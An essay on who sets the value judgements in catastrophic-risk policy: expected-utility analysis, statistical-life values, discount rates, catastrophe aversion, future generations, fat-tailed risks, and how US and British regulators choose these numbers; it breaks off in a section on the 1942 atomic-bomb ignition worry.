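# Whose Values Set the Weights in Catastrophic-Risk Policy

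## What a decision about catastrophic risk has to value

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large-scale harm, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills billions of people. Governments can reduce many of these risks, but only by spending money, forbidding activities, or giving up benefits that a riskier course would have brought. To judge whether a policy is worth these sacrifices, a government needs to know roughly how likely the harm is and how much the policy would reduce the risk. It also has to decide what counts as a harm, how bad that harm is compared with the sacrifices, and how much weight each person's losses get relative to everyone else's. These last three decisions are value judgements that measurement cannot settle, and philosophers, economists and risk analysts disagree about who should make them.

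### One choice, taken apart

A case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* shows where value judgements enter such decisions. Shulman and Thornley consider whether the US government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years on a package of precautions. The package consists of prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on the safety of artificial intelligence. They expect it to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over those ten years by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

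The options are to fund the package or not (a real government would have more, such as funding half of it or waiting). The outcomes are what might follow from each option, and each outcome has a probability. To compare outcomes, the government needs a utility metric, a scale on which to score them, which might be money, lives, years of life or wellbeing. It needs value weights, numbers that fix how much a loss to one person counts relative to a loss to another, or a loss now relative to a loss in fifty years. And it needs a decision rule that turns all this into a choice. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility:

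EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an option and *s* is a state of the world, meaning everything relevant that the government does not control. The term p(s) is the probability of that state, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the government picks *a* and the state is *s*. The sum runs over all the states, so the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

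To defend their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge collection of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they hold that in at least one world in a thousand the package would prevent a catastrophe. That way of thinking sorts the worlds into three states. Let *c* be the utility lost by paying for the package and *L* the utility lost in a catastrophe, and suppose the two losses simply add up. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85 per cent, which gives:

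| State of the world | Probability | Utility if funded | Utility if not funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, with or without the package | 98.15% | −c | 0 |
| A catastrophe that the package would prevent | 0.10% | −c | −L |
| A catastrophe that happens anyway | 1.75% | −c − L | −L |

Funding the package has an expected utility of −c − 0.0175L, and not funding it has −0.0185L. The package is worth buying if 0.001L is greater than c, meaning that the catastrophe (L) would be more than a thousand times as bad as the bill (c).

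Evidence can inform the "thousand" and the factual side of *L* and *c*, including how many people a given pathogen would kill and what the monitoring network would cost. But epidemiology can't settle how a government should compare five billion deaths with $400 billion less for hospitals, pensions and private spending. Nor can it settle whether *L* should include deaths abroad or the lives of people who would never be born. The last question matters greatly to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Some of them regard human extinction as an overwhelming loss mainly because it would rule out future generations, and on that view *L* is far larger than any cost a government could incur.

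Even the simplest metric, a count of deaths, reflects a choice of values. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent defends counting lives by arguing that the value people place on lives is more widely shared and more strongly held than most others. He grants that this metric cannot represent the variety of values people bring to a policy debate, but argues that anyone who wants a different basis for policy on extinction risks would first have to establish a fairly firm consensus on what it should be.

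The probabilities in the formula depend partly on judgement. No event has killed five billion people, so nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley rely instead on near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, on statistical models and trends, and on published estimates. Their figure of 1.85 per cent per decade comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent a century if the risks are independent, and the per-decade figure assumes that the danger stays constant. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that such estimates involve difficult judgement calls.

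People disagree about how a government should act on such uncertain numbers. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* separates cases by how much the decision-maker knows. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. For a climate catastrophe, we may only be able to say that the chance lies within some range, such as 10 to 20 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, he argues, expert figures are guesses, and it may be imprudent to base a decision on them. A government that has only a range could use maxmin expected utility, which means calculating each option's expected utility for every probability in the range and choosing the option whose lowest result is highest. A government with no probabilities could compare only the worst possible outcomes. It could also wait for better evidence, or follow some version of the precautionary principle, which demands special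 care where the science is uncertain and the potential harm catastrophic. These rules can lead to different policies on the same evidence, and choosing among them means deciding how cautious to be on other people's behalf.

Some people also reject an implication of expected utility that holds even where the probabilities are firm. In the sum above, the 1.85 per cent dropped out and only the reduction mattered. As Stefánsson points out, under the formula a cut in risk from 1 per cent to zero is worth exactly as much as a cut from 51 per cent to 50, and one may doubt that this holds for catastrophes.

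A related question is whether deaths that come all at once are worse than the same number spread out. When a train fire at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Stefánsson remarks that few would use that word for the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, and that the falling road toll was a cause for celebration. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proposed that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with the smaller probability and the larger toll is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Catastrophe aversion is the judgement that the more catastrophic risk is also worse. A government that shares this judgement can build it into *u* by making each further death in a single event count for more than the one before. A government that simply adds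 up deaths rejects catastrophe aversion, perhaps without realising it.

### Putting a price on the risk

Governments rarely write down a utility function, but many use cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts convert a policy's effects into money and recommend the policy if its benefits exceed its costs. They usually base the conversion on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for a benefit. Economists estimate this from surveys or from people's behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job.

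Analysts derive the value of a statistical life from such figures. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and the lower risk would prevent one death among them on average. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, though the name misleads many people into thinking that this is the price of a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the same figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) also defines the quantity as willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, in a notice that withdraws the commission's 2024 guidance on how to estimate it.

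The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down a future benefit or harm. The usual defence is that money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to run their analyses at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The government revised its general instructions for such analyses in 2023, then rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

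Shulman and Thornley use these tools to value the package's benefits. A catastrophe that kills five billion out of fewer than nine billion people would give each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. These are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion against a cost of $400 billion. In the table's terms, *L* is about $646 trillion, which exceeds the $400 trillion threshold.

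Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose inputs unfavorable to the package, and it still passes the cost-benefit test. But the calculation depends on many value weights. It counts all Americans equally, regardless of age, and gives a death ten years from now about half the weight of a death today. It gives no weight to deaths outside the United States, although Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including them. It also measures how bad death is by what people would pay to avoid it, and a different measure would change the margin by which the package passes.

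### Authorised, or merely tolerated

Suppose the government accepts this calculation and buys the package. Supporters might say that Congress was entitled to decide and approved the money under rules that bind everyone who will pay. Or they might say that voters will tolerate the decision. Writers on catastrophic risk often fail to distinguish these claims, but either can be true without the other.

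Shulman and Thornley are mostly concerned with what voters will accept. They call a policy democratically unacceptable if a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They apply the term to a policy based on the longtermist premise that a future without any later generations would be a moral loss large enough to outweigh almost everything else. Such a policy could require higher taxes and cuts to Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They predict that a government that tried this would lose the support of most of its citizens. Polls and elections could test this prediction. They also mention clear moral objections to imposing such a policy, but set them aside because the prediction is enough for their argument.

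Democratic legitimacy belongs with those moral objections. A decision has this legitimacy when the people or procedures that made it were entitled to decide for those it binds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this normative idea with the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe in its authority. Weber's idea is close to acceptability but not identical with it, since a voter may believe that a government had the right to raise a tax and still vote it out for doing so.

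An agency economist who lowers a discount rate in a technical annex will probably meet no resistance, because hardly any voters will hear of it. Their silence does not show that the economist had the standing to decide how much the next generation counts. Conversely, a parliamentary majority may raise fuel taxes after an election fought on that question and lose the next election because of the increase. The increase would be unacceptable in Shulman and Thornley's sense, but legitimate while it was in force.

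Political philosophers have long disagreed about what makes authority legitimate, and the main positions have different consequences for value weights. John Locke grounded political authority in the consent of the governed, express or tacit. Nobody consents separately to a discount rate, so on his view a weight has only the consent people have given to the state that sets it. John Rawls held that power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons that do not depend on any contested moral or religious doctrine. The longtermist premise about unborn generations seems to be such a doctrine. But Rawls applied the restriction mainly to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which may not include a vaccine budget. Theories that descend from Jean-Jacques Rousseau require a process in which everyone relevant can take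 part as an equal, which would count against weights that officials choose among themselves. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. A competent risk agency might pass that test without any vote on its weights.

Shulman and Thornley defend cost-benefit analysis largely on the grounds that citizens are likely to accept the results. The method is based on citizens' willingness to pay, so it tends not to require much more of them than is in their own interest. They add that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, which is closer to an argument about legitimacy. But this leaves open whether people have had a say when an economist infers their preferences from their wages.

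### What is different about catastrophe

These questions also arise in road safety, but they are harder for a global catastrophe, first because the harm is shared. A nervous driver can buy a safer car, but hardly anyone can buy a private reduction in the chance of nuclear war. Everyone, cautious or reckless, gets the same level of protection, set by the same weights. Few people have much reason to work for that protection. Shulman and Thornley describe a collective action problem in which people who campaign for a safer world bear a large part of the burden but receive a small part of the benefit, and politicians have little more incentive than anyone else.

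The harm may also be irreversible. Democracies correct many bad decisions by letting voters remove a government and reverse its policies. That would help little after five billion deaths and not at all after extinction, so if the public is to have a say over the weights, it must have it before the catastrophe.

Experience will seldom show whether the weights were sensible. If the package does exactly what Shulman and Thornley expect at a minimum, it has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, though it might well prevent smaller disasters. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which finances preparedness for disease outbreaks, says the return on such investments is hard to show, partly because it is hard to put a figure on a disaster that did not happen and because standard cost-benefit analysis copes poorly with unpredictable losses on the scale of a generation. Voters who judge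 by results will see what the policy cost but very little of its benefit. They might therefore reject a policy that was worth the money, or keep a government that risked their lives and was lucky.

Most of the people at risk have no vote in the decision. If everyone on Earth faces the same danger, Americans would make up about 4% of the dead. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about a fifth of the American years of life the package would save belong to people not yet born in 2025, and a calculation that covered extinction could add every later generation. American voters could authorise a weight of zero for a farmer in Nigeria or a child born in 2090, and renew it at every election, without either having a say.

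## How the choice of metric changes the answer

When a government discounts future harms, it sets how much a child born in 2090 counts, even if no one intended that. It makes similar choices when it adds up deaths, decides whether to count people who may never be born, and judges how bad the worst outcome could be. Any of these choices can reverse a recommendation even if the forecasts stay the same.

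### Discounting

Economists often build the discount rate from a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, the goods and services people use. δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference, which discounts people's wellbeing merely because it comes later. g is the forecast growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η at 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η at 2 it is worth a quarter as much. If our descendants will be richer than we are, η × g is a reason to spend less on them, even for someone who cares about them as much as about the living.

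The best-known dispute over these numbers began after Nicholas Stern called for prompt, strong emissions cuts in his 2006 review of climate economics for the UK government. The American economist William Nordhaus, who favored modest cuts at first and tighter ones later based on his own model, replied that Stern's conclusion depended on using a very low discount rate.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
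| δ, pure time preference | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η, how fast extra consumption loses value | 1 | 2 |
| g, growth per person | 1.3% | about 2% |
| r, discount rate | 1.4% | about 5.5% |
| Value today of a $1 trillion harm in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

Holding Nordhaus's rate at 5.5 per cent for a century is a simplification, because that rate is an average for the coming decades and falls later in his model. Suppose that a program costing $50 billion today would certainly prevent the harm. The program is worth far more than it costs at Stern's rate, and far less at Nordhaus's. Part of the gap between the rates arises because the two men expected different growth. But if both assume growth of 2 per cent, Stern's values still give a rate of only 2.1 per cent, at which preventing the harm is worth $125 billion today, more than the program costs.

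Stern thought the only good reason to give future people's wellbeing less weight was that they might not exist. His rate of 0.1 per cent represents the yearly chance of human extinction, which compounds to nearly 10 per cent a century. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5 per cent, the wellbeing of someone living a hundred years from now has less than a quarter of the weight of ours.

Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the interest rate in his model matched the market return on capital, and he did not defend 1.5 per cent as the correct moral weight. One argument for matching the market is that $4.7 billion invested at 5.5 per cent would grow to $1 trillion in a century, so a government that spends more than $4.7 billion to prevent $1 trillion of harm a century from now leaves future generations worse off than if it had invested the money for them. The other argument, a political one, is that millions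 of people show how they weigh the present against the future by saving and borrowing. Nordhaus complained that the Stern Review had instead adopted the standpoint of a planner for the whole world.

Economists and philosophers who derive the rate from ethics reply that market rates reflect how living people trade off their own present and future consumption. Someone can be impatient for a new car without thinking that a stranger born in 2090 matters less. The unborn do not trade in these markets, and rich savers influence the rate more than poor ones do. The investment argument also works only if someone actually sets the $4.7 billion aside and every government leaves it alone for a century.

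Experts' values still affect the discount rate when it is based on market interest rates. With growth at 2 per cent, a δ of 1.5 per cent and an η of 2 give a rate of 5.5 per cent, as do a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 2.7. An economist who picks the second pair treats the generations almost equally and cares much more about inequality. The economist cannot tell from interest rates which pair is right, and must also choose which interest rate to match, since government bonds usually return much less than shares.

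Stern's ethics were open to dispute too. In a simple growth model where all income comes from capital earning 4 per cent, a society that followed his δ and η would save 97.5 per cent of its income, which hardly anyone thinks we owe future generations. Raising η to 2 halves that figure. In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) objected that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, on which people may justifiably care more about those close to them than about strangers. They trace this view to David Hume and think it is probably close to public attitudes around the world. It would justify some discounting on moral grounds, without relying on markets, though perhaps not at a constant yearly rate. A woman who cares more about her children than about her great-grandchildren, for example, may care equally about people in 2300 and 2400. According to Dietz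 and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, Stern's team had little if any engagement with lay people, so he was badly placed to answer the claim about public attitudes.

The economist Martin Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) he also argued that economists are much less sure of the right rate than they think. This uncertainty favours the lower rate. If 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be right, the average present value of the $1 trillion harm is about $127 billion, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 2.1 per cent, well below the midpoint of 3.45 per cent.

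### Many deaths at once

Standard cost-benefit analysis counts only the expected number of deaths, so it has no premium for avoiding a catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, note that the popular economic models of climate change are neutral in the same way. To see what hangs on this, suppose that a government can afford to remove only one of two dangers. One will kill 100 people for certain. The other has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million, which is also 100 deaths in expectation. Let the badness of *d* deaths be *d* to the power *k*:

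| k | Badness of 100 certain deaths | Expected badness of the gamble | Danger to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 6.3 | The certain deaths |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 1.2 | 251 | 1,585 | The gamble |

The gamble is about 6.3 times worse than the certain deaths if *k* is 1.2, and about 6.3 times better if *k* is 0.8.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Rheinberger and Treich discuss, holds that losing 200 million Americans would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. One reason to agree is that, as Stefánsson notes, some losses destabilise the social order. But an analyst could leave the exponent *k* at 1 and count those effects directly, by estimating how many survivors would then die of hunger or disorder. Using a higher exponent as well might count the same harm twice.

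A concern for fairness can conflict with a concern to avoid catastrophe. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that anyone who wants risk spread evenly, and who judges outcomes by the number of deaths, must be willing to gamble on how many people die. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with two people. Either Ann dies for certain and Bob is safe, or each faces an independent 50 per cent risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, so someone who cares about fairness will want to share the risk. But sharing it creates a 25 per cent chance that both die, with a 50 per cent chance that one dies and a 25 per cent chance that neither does.

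If f(d) is the badness of *d* deaths and f(0) is zero, someone who prefers the shared risk holds that 0.25 × f(2) + 0.5 × f(1) is less than f(1). This means that f(2) is less than twice f(1), so the second death adds less badness than the first. In the scoring above, that requires a *k* below 1, while catastrophe aversion requires a *k* above 1.

In *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982), the philosopher John Broome rejects the inference, arguing that utility functions of the kind Keeney used are incompatible with valuing fairness and therefore lead to an invalid conclusion about gambling with lives. Someone who prefers the shared risk may care about how the chances of death are distributed, and a function of the death toll alone cannot represent that concern. Broome's argument seems right, but it defends catastrophe aversion only by giving the government another value to weigh.

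Keeney also assumed, as Rheinberger and Treich point out, that people's risks are statistically independent. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, they face the same risk, but they never both die. Anyone who wants equal outcomes would still be dissatisfied with the toss. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective, they should all board the same one, so that nobody is likely to be left bereaved. If a nuclear war threatens everyone about equally, fairness gives little reason to prefer the larger gamble. The conflict Keeney described matters more for local decisions, such as where to put a dangerous laboratory.

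Surveys have asked the public to make choices like Keeney's. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group or let everyone in the group run an equal and independent risk. Rheinberger and Treich describe a version with a group of 100 people, in which 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death, the catastrophe-averse answer. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

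Most of the later evidence agrees with Keller and Sarin. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic risk, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground, 67 per cent of 222 respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 per cent thought the single accident worse. Rheinberger's own experiment on road deaths gave an estimate of 0.84 for *k*, at which the gamble in the table would be about 4.4 times better than the certain deaths. That comparison extrapolates far beyond the experiment, which covered accidents with between one and six deaths a year.

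Officials' preferences may differ from the public's. A sample of 22 senior French administrators showed strong catastrophe aversion. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while administrators split about evenly between preventing those and preventing rare large ones. The wording of a question also affects the answers. Druckman asked people to choose between a program under which 400 of 600 people would certainly die and one with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When he described the outcomes as lives saved, 68 per cent chose the certain outcome. The share was 23 per cent when he described them as deaths and 43 per cent when he gave both descriptions.

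These surveys are weak grounds for setting *k* in a policy on global catastrophes. Most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and respondents typically had to ignore what the policies would cost. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss the hypothesis that people's feelings do not intensify in proportion to the death toll. If that explains the answers, a *k* below 1 results from a limit of human imagination, and many respondents might reject it if they thought it over.

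### People who might never exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last one per cent could prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

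With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only living people count, extinction is about one per cent worse. If possible future people count fully too, and the survivors' descendants would number a billion at any one time, live for 80 years each and last for a million years, extinction also prevents 12.5 trillion lives. The gap between the two wars is then almost 1,600 times as large as the gap between peace and the 99 per cent war.

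Suppose a government must choose between two treaties that cost the same. Treaty A cuts the chance of the war that kills 99 per cent of people by one percentage point, and treaty B cuts the chance of the war that kills everyone by a tenth of a point. If we count only people alive today, A saves 79 million lives in expectation and B saves 8 million. If we also count everyone who might live in the future, B saves 12.5 billion, far more than A.

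This reversal also depends on a factual question, whether the survivors would recover, and on δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted. If the 99 per cent war carried a one-in-ten chance that the survivors would die out without recovering, the treaties would be about equally good. Even at Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent a year, the 12.5 trillion future lives count for only as much as 12.5 billion, and treaty A is better again. At 1.5 per cent, all future generations together count for about a tenth as much as the people alive today. A government that discounts wellbeing at either rate has therefore largely settled Parfit's question, perhaps unknowingly.

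Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off for it. Extinction is then terrible because eight billion people die. Parfit raised the main difficulty for these views. A policy that uses up the world's resources also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who later live in the depleted world would not have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, yet it seems clearly wrong. On the rival total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. This view avoids the difficulty, but it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all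 flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

Someone who rejects the total view can still think extinction uniquely bad, for instance because it would end science and art and leave earlier generations' projects unfinished. They would find it harder to say how many lives that loss is equivalent to.

Willingness to pay does not solve the problem, because people who may never exist cannot pay. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to price human extinction in 2100 by multiplying a population of 12 billion by $28 million each, which gives $336 quadrillion. This total leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Rheinberger and Treich report that Posner chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but that other writers still consider his total far too small.

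### Extreme tails

In all these examples the worst outcome had a definite size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be. His answer, now known as the dismal theorem, was that under certain conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite and the usual comparison of costs and benefits breaks down.

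The theorem starts from how little evidence scientists have about events far outside past experience. When analysts take this ignorance into account, the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall slowly as the outcomes get worse, which gives the distribution a "fat tail". Weitzman pooled 22 studies of how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, added a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, and assumed a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C. The theorem doesn't depend on these figures, which he called extremely crude. They now look too high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that a doubling would very likely bring between 2 and 5°C of warming.

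It depends on a race between probability and harm. Take η = 3, so that each tenfold fall in consumption is about a hundred times as bad as the one before, and suppose that each is only fifty times less likely:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Badness | Probability × badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| a hundredth | 1 in 5 million | 10,000 | 0.002 |
| a thousandth | 1 in 250 million | 1 million | 0.004 |
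| a ten-thousandth | 1 in 12.5 billion | 100 million | 0.008 |

Each row adds twice as much as the row above it, so the expected loss grows without limit. If each row were a thousand times less likely than the one above it, the amounts added would shrink and the sum would approach a finite number.

An infinite expected loss would oblige a society to give up almost everything for a little more safety. To avoid this, Weitzman limited the loss with a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. It represents how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction. He accepts that the analysis then depends critically on this number, which the analyst has to supply from outside the model.

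The table shows how much the choice of limit can matter. If giving up one per cent of consumption would remove the entire risk, the sacrifice is a loss of about 0.02 on the table's scale. When no outcome can be worse than a million, the expected loss from the risk is about 0.007, so the policy fails. When the limit is a trillion, the expected loss is about 0.064, so the policy passes. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and no society has ever been able to show which limit is right.

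In his lecture slides *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman roughly estimated the value of avoiding catastrophic warming. He put the value of a statistical life at about 200 years of income and treated 10°C of warming as the death of the planet. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, avoiding that risk was worth 6.4 years of income if the probability distribution of warming had a fat tail and 0.16 years if it had a thin one. Doubling the 200-year figure would double both results. He noted that 200 years might be too low, because the death of the Earth is worse than the death of one person, and that the result might be too high, because the damage would come centuries from now and he had not discounted it.

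Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions beyond a fat tail. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption *c* behaves like *c* to the power *m* near zero, and expected utility is finite only if *m* + 2 − η is greater than zero. For example, it is finite when *m* is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but not when *m* is 1 and η is 3.5. Whether the loss is infinite therefore depends partly on η, which he and Stern had set differently.

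Nordhaus also thought it unrealistic to treat the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. But real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Stefánsson quotes a simpler doubt from Broome: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet."

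Another of Nordhaus's objections is that the theorem includes no policies. An infinite expected loss cannot guide action if it stays infinite whatever the government does. For example, if no available policy could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not influence the choice of policy, however bad they would be. He also argued that the Earth's past climate puts an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, and that the distribution of the worst recorded economic collapses does not have a fat enough tail to trigger the theorem. The economic evidence covers only collapses that somebody survived to record, so it is weaker for a risk of extinction.

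These replies remove the infinity, and Nordhaus agreed that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal. But the replies do not settle how large the maximum loss should be. A finite planet limits how many people can die in one event. An analyst who counts only the living could set the maximum at about eight billion lives, while one who accepts Parfit's view of extinction would set it in the trillions.

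## Who sets the values now

Someone has to decide whether to count the worst possible loss as eight billion lives or trillions, and how steeply to discount it. The people who decide now are mostly officials, scientists and company staff. Some work under a statute and invite public comment before choosing a number. Others have answered to hardly anyone outside their laboratory or firm.

### American regulators

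US federal agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the government's general instructions for analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, writes the circular. Congress told OMB in 2000 to issue such guidelines but let it choose the rates. In the 2003 version, OMB based its 7 per cent rate on the average pre-tax return on private capital and its 3 per cent rate on the return on long-term government bonds.

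OMB reopened the question twenty years later. It published a draft in April 2023 with a default rate of 1.7 per cent, took public comments, and had a contractor help select outside experts for a peer review. The final text, issued that November, raised the rate to 2.0 per cent, mainly because OMB had switched to a different inflation index to calculate the real return on government bonds. A harm of $1 billion thirty years from now is worth $603 million today at the draft rate and $552 million at the final one.

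The revision also covered how to weigh effects on different people. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB kept two of the draft's recommendations. Agencies could count effects outside the United States, and they could use distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. OMB chose an η of 1.4 for these weights, so a dollar for someone on half the median income would count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone on the median.

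OMB's own reviewers objected to parts of this. One of them, Viscusi, recommended a discount rate above 1.7 per cent and wanted agencies to report domestic benefits whenever they reported global ones (*Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*). *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* calls the advice "an ignored consensus" in its full title. Broughel (2023), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the more basic objection that a social discount rate is a normative choice reflecting an ideological decision by analysts, and that OMB should say so openly. That seems right, and it also applies to the rates of 3 and 7 per cent.

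President Trump ordered the return to the 2003 version on 31 January 2025 without a new round of public comment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then told its staff to go back to the older rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At those rates, 3 and 7 per cent, the same $1 billion harm is worth $412 million or $131 million today. Cordes (2026), one of the eight peer reviewers, has since renewed the case for updating the instructions, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, but agencies still use the older rates.

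Each department chooses its own value of a statistical life, within broad guidance from OMB. The Department of Transportation sets the $14.2 million figure and updates it for inflation and rising incomes, while the EPA has long used a different figure from 26 older studies, most of them about wages. The public rarely hears of these numbers but can react strongly when it does. In 2002, the EPA's analysis of an air-pollution bill included an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 per cent less than those of younger people. Groups representing older Americans protested against the "senior death discount", and the head of the agency dropped it the following year.

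### British nuclear limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a risk acceptance criterion, a level of risk above which an activity is forbidden or allowed only with further safeguards. It applies to the chance that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a given person outside the site. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the same two figures but gives them per plant-year. Under a separate ONR target, the chance that an accident at a site kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

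These limits grew out of a public planning inquiry that the barrister Frank Layfield held in the 1980s into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. He concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. He therefore recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. Its officials did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and revised it in 1992 after inviting comments.

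The officials reasoned from dangers that people already lived with. They judged that a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers in dangerous trades would ordinarily accept, and made that the limit for nuclear workers. They set a limit ten times stricter for the public, on whom the risk is imposed. They regarded a risk of 1 in a million as very low compared with the ordinary hazards of life.

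So the regulator published its reasoning and heard objections to it, which is more than most of the bodies in this section have done. But it inferred what people would tolerate from what they were putting up with. A miner who stays in a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby has accepted the risk only in a weak sense, and it is a further step to use his case as a guide for a family living next to a reactor. (Citizens had a more direct part in a later decision about radioactive waste, through a committee that the government set up in 2003.)

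### Physicists and the end of the world

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy all life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, reportedly said he would have stopped it if the chance had been greater than three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

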